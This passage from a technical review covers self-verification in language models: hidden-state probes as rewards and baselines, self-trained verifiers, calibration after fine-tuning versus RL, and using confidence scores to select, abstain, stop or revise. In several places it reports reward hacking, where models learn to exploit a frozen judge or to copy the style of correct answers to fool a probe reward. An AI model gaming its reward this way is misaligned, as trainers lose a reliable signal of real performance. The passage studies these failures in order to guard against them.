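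The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but the trained model alone accounts for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's announcement, also reports that inserting the original model's corrections reduced later errors by 24.9 points without any reinforcement learning. Most of the 58% reduction therefore came from monitoring and correcting answers during use.

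The 10-point improvement doesn't seem to come from making fewer claims, since the trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states as on the frozen copy's, so training had not noticeably degraded the probes. However, Gemini supplied both the training labels and the test results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would look like successes. Training also lasted only 360 steps. Scoring the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

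A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge is frozen. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which a model learned to exploit a frozen confidence score near step 100, while an online score, which changed with the model, lasted for 150 steps. But online scoring collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. It is unknown whether Goodfire's probes would withstand much longer training.

A student project at Stanford gives a clearer example of a probe failing as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles that ask for an equation combining given numbers to reach a target. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.98, and using it to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 12.1 points. When they trained the model with the same probe as the reward, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points. The model had learned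 to reproduce features of style and layout that had previously accompanied right answers.

An AUROC near 1 is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once a model is trained to maximize the probe's score. The AUROC is measured on answers the model wrote before this training, which then pushes the model toward new answers that score well. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the exact checker's mark, so a wrong answer received almost no reward however high its probe score.

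### A probe as a baseline

A probe can also help training without deciding which answers earn a reward. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, present POISE, which uses one to predict the baseline. The update for an answer $y$ to problem $x$ is proportional to

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $R$ is the outside checker's mark and $b$ is the baseline. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, a good baseline is 0.7. A right attempt then gets a weight of 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.7, so the rarer outcome has the larger effect.

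GRPO's baseline is the average mark of each group of attempts. Larger groups give a better estimate but leave room for fewer problems. With $B$ attempts in total and $m$ per problem, the variance of the update is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\Sigma_b$$

Here $\Sigma_w$ is the variation between attempts at one problem and $\Sigma_b$ is the variation between problems. If the baselines are equally good, trying each problem only once is best. PPO, an older algorithm, allows this by training a second network to predict the baseline, but that network is usually as large as the base model and roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

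POISE replaces the second network with a linear probe trained to predict how often the model solves the problem. The probe's inputs are averaged hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, along with a measure of how spread out the token probabilities were. The ability to tell easy problems from hard ones inflates a verifier's apparent skill, but a baseline needs it.

Reading the reasoning creates a difficulty, because a baseline must not depend on the attempt it adjusts. If it doesn't, its average effect on the update is zero:

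$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so their sum can't change. But if $b$ depends on $y$, $b$ can't move outside the sum and the argument fails. A probe that judged every attempt perfectly would output a baseline equal to each attempt's mark, so every difference $R - b$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

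POISE therefore makes two independent attempts at each problem and predicts the baseline for each from the hidden states of the other:

$$A_1 = R(x,y_1) - g(\phi_2), \qquad A_2 = R(x,y_2) - g(\phi_1)$$

Here $g$ is the probe and $\phi_i$ is its input from attempt $i$. The other attempt indicates how hard the problem is for the model, but carries no information about the random variation in this one. The probe also trains across attempts, taking its input from one and using the other's mark as the target. It updates only after producing the current baselines.

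In maths training with Qwen3-4B, POISE raised the average score on seven tests from 25.8% to 50.1%. The score reached only 40.7% when each attempt supplied its own baseline instead of taking it from another attempt. It reached 47.5% when a probe that read only the prompt set the baseline, and 49.3% with PPO, which used a full-sized second network.

Choi and colleagues trained two models on problems from six fields and tested them on 17 benchmarks. The models did modestly better with POISE than with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that used eight attempts per problem and so covered fewer problems. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE and 56.8% with DAPO, while OLMo-3-7B averaged 49.9% and 48.0%. Using the other attempt's mark directly as the baseline, without a probe of the hidden states, gave 56.4% and 48.3%, close to DAPO's results. The probe's predictions stayed about as accurate throughout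 training, presumably because it kept learning from recent attempts.

### Learning from reference answers

A checker's mark shows that a model's solution is wrong, but not where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan try to locate the error with Self-Trained Verification (STV). They rely on the fact that a model can often find an error it missed in its own solution when it also sees a correct one.

The same model plays two roles. As the teacher, it reads the problem, an attempt and the reference solution, then writes a verdict with an explanation. As the student, it does the same without the reference. Training brings the student's token probabilities closer to the teacher's on text that the student writes. A second objective rewards verdicts that match the true label:

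$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the student, $V^*$ is the teacher, $y^*$ is the reference and $D$ measures the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Once training ends, the verifier works without references. Training the student on explanations the teacher had written in advance brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest this is because the student never practises continuing from its own text, which differs from the teacher's.

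In one experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted maths problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. The model wrote a solution, the verifier commented on it, and the model revised it, for up to 20 rounds. On problems that the model sometimes solved, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. On science questions that the model had never solved in earlier sampling, accuracy was 1.5% without verification, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

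Better explanations account for part of this. Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with true labels, so that only the comments differed. On the harder maths problems that the model could sometimes solve, comments from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect, and STV's comments added another 3.2.

They then froze the trained verifier and used its comments while training the model that writes solutions. The reward depended on whether the final revised answer matched the reference, so a lenient verdict couldn't produce a reward. Even first attempts improved, from 36.7% to 47.7% on those problems, although ordinary RLVR had stopped helping.

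In another run relevant to always-yes collapse, the model commented on its own solutions as it trained, with no separate verifier. Its first-attempt accuracy still rose from 23.7% to 29.8% across both groups of maths problems, compared with 31.2% with the STV verifier. One set of weights wrote and judged the answers, as in the unprotected Soft-SVeRL run, but here the reward came from outside the model. Sharing weights therefore seems safe enough when the verdict is used only as advice, at least over this amount of training.

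### How training changes confidence

Even when labels come from outside the model, the form of the reward affects what the model's probabilities mean. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy loss teaches the model to say "yes" to it with probability 0.7. If each correct verdict earns one point and each incorrect one earns nothing, saying "yes" with that probability earns 0.58 points on average, while always saying "yes" earns 0.7. Reinforcement learning with this reward, unlike RLCR's, therefore pushes the model towards certainty even though the labels are accurate.

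Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks, including trivia, grade-school maths and news classification. All versions used the same underlying data, which included right and wrong answers for the model to judge. The team measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options or, for free-form answers, to "Yes" and "No". DPO, the third method in the table, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

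| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both reduced calibration error, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper says both methods made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it failed to repair the model's confidence. Finding out how much damage the earlier round did would require a comparison with the model before reinforcement learning.

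Supervised fine-tuning did repair the calibration. Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. In the fifth-lowest group, about 44% to 45% of answers were right for all three models, but average confidence was 1.000 for the starting model, 0.011 for the GRPO model, and 0.457 for the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning had left the scores near 0 or 1 and moved the point where they jump from one to the other.

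The repair required examples in the model's own style. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues sampled the model's answers and kept the correct ones as training targets, then taught it to judge a mix of right and wrong answers. Training on the maths dataset's original solutions lowered maths accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. Trivia accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. All seven test sets came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the low calibration error may not carry over to new subjects.

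## What does self-verification gain in use, and at what cost?

A confidence score matters only if it changes what a system does. The system can use it to decide which of several answers to submit, whether to submit any, when to stop generating, and whether to ask the model to try again.

| Decision | What the score must get right | Does it need calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among answers to one question | The order of right and wrong answers to that question | No, except for weighted voting |
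| Decline to answer | The order of answers across questions | Only to set a cut-off without labelled answers |
| Stop early | The order of partial or first attempts | Only to set a cut-off without labelled answers |
| Try again | Which answers are wrong and also fixable | No, but the operator must know how often a second attempt helps or harms |

AUROC over a whole test set is a fair guide to declining, while within-question AUROC is the better guide to choosing.

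### Choosing among several answers

The simplest way to choose among several sampled answers is majority voting, which submits the most common answer and needs no verifier. A verifier that needs labels and access to hidden states should at least do better than majority voting.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) built a verifier module with about 2 million parameters. Its input is the base model's last-layer hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, so a solution becomes a sequence of at most 100 vectors. A linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers, a two-layer transformer combines the steps, and a final layer turns their average into one score. Training uses the pairwise loss that reward models use for ranked answers, averaged over every pair of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Because both solutions in a pair answer the same problem, recognising hard problems doesn't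 lower the loss. The loss also doesn't push scores for different problems onto one scale, so the score is suited to choosing among answers to a problem but not to deciding when to decline to answer.

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four sets of maths problems with four Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. HSRM picked one of eight solutions to each problem. It matched or beat a text verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set. A text reward model with 7 billion parameters did better than HSRM on the harder sets, especially AIME.

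The small text verifier may be a weak baseline. In a separate test, Li and Zhu trained an even smaller text encoder from scratch on the same solutions. Its within-question AUROC was 0.519, barely above chance, compared with 0.714 for hidden states. But the encoder was trained on solutions to only 500 problems, so a stronger text model might extract much more from the text.

Li and Zhu don't report majority voting, but they compare HSRM with scores that need no extra computation, such as token probability, entropy and length. HSRM beat the best of these scores, picked with hindsight for each combination, 12 times, tied twice and lost twice, with an average lead of 0.6 percentage points. Without thinking mode, its within-question AUROC on the two easier sets was between about 0.54 and 0.72, which helps explain the small lead. The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 also varies from 67% to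 77% between experiments, perhaps because of different test splits, so leads of under a point mean little.

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes LiLaVe, a verifier built for Llama 3.1 8B. LiLaVe uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small trees, rather than a neural network. The trees score 80 hidden states, taken from the last 16 tokens at five layers, and LiLaVe averages the results. On MATH500 it had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for two text verifiers with 8 billion parameters. Those verifiers were trained on more than 250,000 examples, but the examples came from other models, so only LiLaVe's training data included Llama's mistakes.

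Submitting the answer with the highest LiLaVe score worked worse than plain majority voting once the number of samples grew, because more samples bring more chances for a wrong answer to get a very high score. A weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer, did better than majority voting on all four test sets. The lead was clearest on MATH. On two sets of grade-school problems, it was slight and shrank with more samples.

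Weighted voting is the only selection method that depends on the values of the scores, not just their order. Suppose one attempt gives "12" with a score of 0.9 and three give "15" with a score of 0.4 each. "15" wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If recalibration lowers each 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the 0.9 unchanged, "12" wins by 0.9 to 0.6, even though the attempts are still ranked in the same order.

CLUE trains no network at all. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, take the hidden states at the start and end of a model's reasoning, in all $L$ layers, and subtract one from the other:

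$$\Delta h = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}, \qquad d(\Delta h, V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|\Delta h_l - V_l\big\|$$

CLUE averages $\Delta h$ over 10,000 correct traces and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. It classifies a new trace by which average $V$ is closer to the trace's own $\Delta h$. When it ranks several traces, it uses only their distance from the average for correct traces.

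Each cell in the next table gives the percent accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts, then of CLUE's top pick, then of a majority vote among CLUE's 16 highest-ranked attempts. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 56.7 / 66.7 / 70.0 | 36.7 / 40.0 / 43.3 | 44.4 / 46.5 / 44.4 |
| Polaris 4B | 80.0 / 83.3 / 80.0 | 80.0 / 76.7 / 83.3 | 56.6 / 52.5 / 59.6 |
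| DeepSeek 8B | 90.0 / 90.0 / 93.3 | 83.3 / 83.3 / 86.7 | 61.1 / 56.6 / 62.6 |

The best-known result is the rise from 56.7% to 70.0%, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat in the conference version, *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. AIME has 30 problems, so that rise is four problems, and the other AIME gains from the filtered vote are one or two. CLUE's top pick lost to majority voting in three of the nine cases, while the filtered vote won seven and lost none, so CLUE seems most useful for removing bad attempts before a vote. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a method based on token probabilities did about as well without any labels.

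CLUE was much weaker outside maths. On questions from law, finance, physics and other fields, it classified 60.4% of Nemotron's answers correctly, ahead of GPT-4o's 54.0%. But based on the published counts for the two classes, 1,263 and 2,737, always giving the more common verdict would probably have scored about 68%.

All these tests use questions with a short final answer, which makes voting possible. Code changes and agent runs have no short final answer to count, so there are fewer alternatives to a judge like the one Kwok and colleagues used on coding tasks.

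### Declining to answer

A system that can decline to answer must balance coverage, the share of questions it answers, against selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the ten-answer example, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Answering only the five questions with a score of 0.9 lowers coverage to 50% and risk to 20%. The system then withholds three wrong answers, but also two right ones.

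Plotting risk at every level of coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, averages the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers over every $k$:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{risk}(k)$$

A lower AURC is better. If ties fall in random order, the ten answers have an AURC of about 0.27, compared with 0.40 (the overall error rate) for a constant score and 0.11 for a perfect ranking. Changing the scores from 0.9 and 0.6 to the calibrated 0.8 and 0.4 does not change the risk-coverage curve, but it lets an operator who accepts a 20% error rate set the cut-off at 0.8 straight away. With uncalibrated scores, the operator would have to find the cut-off using labelled answers.

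AURC depends on the base model's accuracy as well as on the score. If a model is right 90% of the time, giving every answer the same score yields an AURC of 0.10, which is better than a perfect ranking of the ten answers achieves. AURC is therefore a fair way to compare scores only when they are applied to the same answers.

Phalod compares P(True) with token probabilities in three models that were not trained to verify their answers, so the comparison tests self-verification by prompting alone. The table gives each model's AURC on school science questions (ARC) and on TruthfulQA.

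| Model and questions | Average log-probability | P(True) | Summed log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC | 0.472 | 0.298 | 0.273 |
| Phi-2, ARC | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.416 | 0.371 | 0.266 |
| Qwen 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.410 |

The summed log-probability beats P(True) in five of the six rows and needs no second pass through the model, although P(True) does much better than the average log-probability on ARC. The choice also depends on how many errors the operator will accept. With an error limit of 10%, the larger Qwen could answer 46% of ARC questions using P(True) and 33% using the sum. When it answered 80% of the questions, however, the sum gave fewer errors, 23.5% compared with 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, with an error limit of 20%, it could answer under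 1% of questions using P(True) and 35% using the sum.

Part of the sum's lead may come from picking better answers rather than from measuring confidence better. Phalod used each log-probability both to pick an answer and to score it, while P(True) scored only the answers picked by the average. On ARC, Phi-2's summed score had a lower AUROC than P(True) but a better AURC, which suggests that the sum picked more correct answers. Running P(True) on the sum's answers would separate the two effects.

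One can also train a model for this decision. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, have a model answer and state its confidence, as in RLCR, but base the reward on AURC. At each step they pool 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions, and sort them by stated confidence. The answer in position $k$ from the top gets a weight

$$w_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{1}{i}$$

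It scores $+w_k$ if right and $-w_k$ if wrong. In a pool of four answers, the weights are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the penalty for the most confident error is about eight times the penalty for the least confident one.

In RLSR, the method of Luo and colleagues, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $w_k(2p-1)$ on average. Considered separately from the other answers, any answer with $p$ above one half earns the most at the top of the ranking, whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.9. Unlike RLCR's Brier reward, this reward doesn't encourage the model to report honest probabilities. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained and tested on questions that require combining several facts, reflect this.

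| Training | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

RLCR was nearly perfectly calibrated, yet its most confident tenth of answers was hardly more accurate than its most confident half. On questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones, while RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. After maths training, the AURC gap on maths was much smaller, 0.24 compared with 0.26.

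Luo and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy. They set each cut-off on 1,272 questions and tested it on 1,273 others. RLSR answered 38 of the test questions (3.0%) with 78.9% accuracy, and RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) with 72.2% accuracy, one correct answer short of the target. Either system would have left at least 97% of the questions to a doctor, because the base models were right less than 60% of the time and no learned ranking could make up for such low accuracy.

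### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues tested a form of early exit that ends a trace once a probe scores an intermediate answer above a cut-off. The score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because one can tune the cut-off on labelled traces.

A system can also stop sampling early. In the conditional voting that Piotrowski and colleagues propose, the base model writes one answer and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is above the cut-off, the system submits that answer. Otherwise it samples $n$ more and takes a majority vote. If a share $q$ of first answers falls below the cut-off, the average number of samples per question is

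$$1 + qn$$

Conditional voting averages 5 samples per question if a quarter of the questions fall below the cut-off and each of those gets 16 extra samples. The right baseline is a plain majority vote with the same total number of samples, and conditional voting beat it over a wide range of smaller totals. However, Piotrowski and colleagues plotted many pairs of cut-off and sample size, and the best pair on a test set looks better than one chosen beforehand. Conditional voting needs hidden states only for the first answer, which avoids the slowdown of extracting them for every sample.

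### Trying again

A second attempt can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the change in accuracy as

$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,f_{\text{wrong}}\,r - a\,f_{\text{right}}\,d$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of first answers, and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ and $f_{\text{right}}$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the score flags for revision. The repair rate $r$ is the share of flagged wrong answers that become right, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of flagged right answers that become wrong.

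In the ten-answer example, revising all ten answers gains $0.4r - 0.6d$, so repairs must be at least 1.5 times as likely as damage to break even. Revising only the five answers with a score of 0.6 gains $0.3r - 0.2d$, which breaks even when repairs are two thirds as likely as damage. A good ranking makes a second attempt worthwhile at a lower repair rate, but it can't help a model that never repairs a wrong answer.

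The prompt strongly affects both rates. Piotrowski and colleagues told Llama that its solution contained mistakes, whether or not it did. Accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points when they did this for every answer. When they did it only for answers with a low LiLaVe score, accuracy rose clearly on linear equations and the harder grade-school problems, and slightly elsewhere. They marked the best cut-off on each test set, and the options included revising nothing, so the best cut-off couldn't show a loss.

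Chen and colleagues found a further problem with how researchers measure such gains. Checkers mark unfinished answers wrong, so a second attempt that merely states the answer looks like a correction. To separate the two, they split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part counts only cases where the program could read both the original and the revised answer. The recovered part comes from cases where it could read only the revised answer, and the lost part from cases where it could read only the original.

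The tests covered Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on MMLU, but only 0.8 points of it came from changes in content rather than formatting. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen gained 10.5 points on the same test, none of it from content. Formatting could also produce an apparent loss. On grade-school maths, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen lost 6.8 points with a prompt that often led to truncated revisions, but gained 1.0 point once the prompt was repaired.

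A revision might still have changed the answer while fixing the format. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the reasoning from both attempts and forced the model to end each with a valid letter or number. In the six cases with the most unreadable first answers, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the part due to content. The 14.5-point gain fell to 5.3 points, so most of it, but perhaps not all, came from format repair.

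After setting formatting aside, Chen and colleagues found that models with 4 billion or more parameters rarely changed an answer on a second look, except on trivia, where they gained 1 to 5 points. The two smallest models changed between 4% and 20% of their answers, usually for the worse. Confidence scores could help little in either case. Choosing which answers to revise could gain the larger models at most 3.6 points, and the smaller models' scores weren't accurate enough to identify the useful revisions. The scores came from token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence, so a hidden-state probe might do better on the small models, but it couldn't add corrections that the larger models don't make.

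Some of LiLaVe's gains could also come from format repair. LiLaVe reads the last 16 tokens, where an answer that stops before its conclusion should be easy to recognise. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't separate format repairs from other corrections.

### What each method costs

The scoring step is the cheapest part of a hidden-state verifier. The table includes what comes before it.

| Method | Labelled answers | Training | Work per answer |
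|---|---|---|---|
| HSRM | 1,280 to 32,000 per problem set | 1,000 updates of a small module | Reads up to 100 hidden states |
| LiLaVe | 5,000 per problem set | 15 minutes on a CPU | Reads 80 hidden states |
| CLUE | 20,000 long traces | Averaging only | Reads two positions in every layer |
| 7B text reward model | None for the operator | None for the operator | Rereads the whole answer |
| Majority vote | None | None | Needs several attempts |

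Collecting labelled answers often takes the most compute, since the base model must write every answer first. At 10,000 tokens per trace, CLUE's 20,000 traces would take 200 million tokens, and Liang and colleagues sampled more traces than that to get equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Li and Zhu labelled about 255,000 solutions with a program, then had a language model review those it marked wrong or could not resolve. The review changed 7,788 labels, nearly all from wrong to right. Fewer labels can be enough to start with. When HSRM was trained on solutions to 25 grade-school problems instead of 500, its accuracy for the smallest model fell from 86.2% to 83.4%, about the same as the best score that needs no labels.

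This work has to be repeated for new subjects and new base models. A LiLaVe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.53 on linear equations. A LiLaVe trained for Llama judged answers from Phi-3.5-mini nearly as well as one trained for Phi, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.93 on MATH500. But Llama then has to process every answer, which gives up most of the saving over a text judge. Training the base model takes even more computation, since RLSR uses 1,536 answers for a single update. Halving the number of answers per question raised AURC only from 0.44 to 0.46.

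Storage depends on how many positions the verifier reads. For Qwen3-8B, 100 hidden states at 16-bit precision take about 0.8 megabytes, so 32,000 training solutions need up to 26 gigabytes. Storing the last layer's hidden state for every token of a 12,000-token trace would take nearly 100 megabytes. The HSRM module takes 4 to 7 megabytes, compared with about 15 gigabytes for the 7-billion-parameter reward model, which usually needs its own GPU.

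Published speed comparisons tend to leave out the time spent writing the answer. LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in 3.4 seconds on a laptop, while a text verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, a speed-up of about 350 times. LiLaVe's time excludes extracting the hidden states. Gnosis took 25 milliseconds, compared with 930 to 2,465 for a reward model, but its time also covers only the scoring. Piotrowski and colleagues estimate that generating and verifying an answer becomes at most twice as fast overall when the text verifier is as large as the base model. The actual speed-up is probably smaller, because a model reads a finished answer much faster than it writes one.
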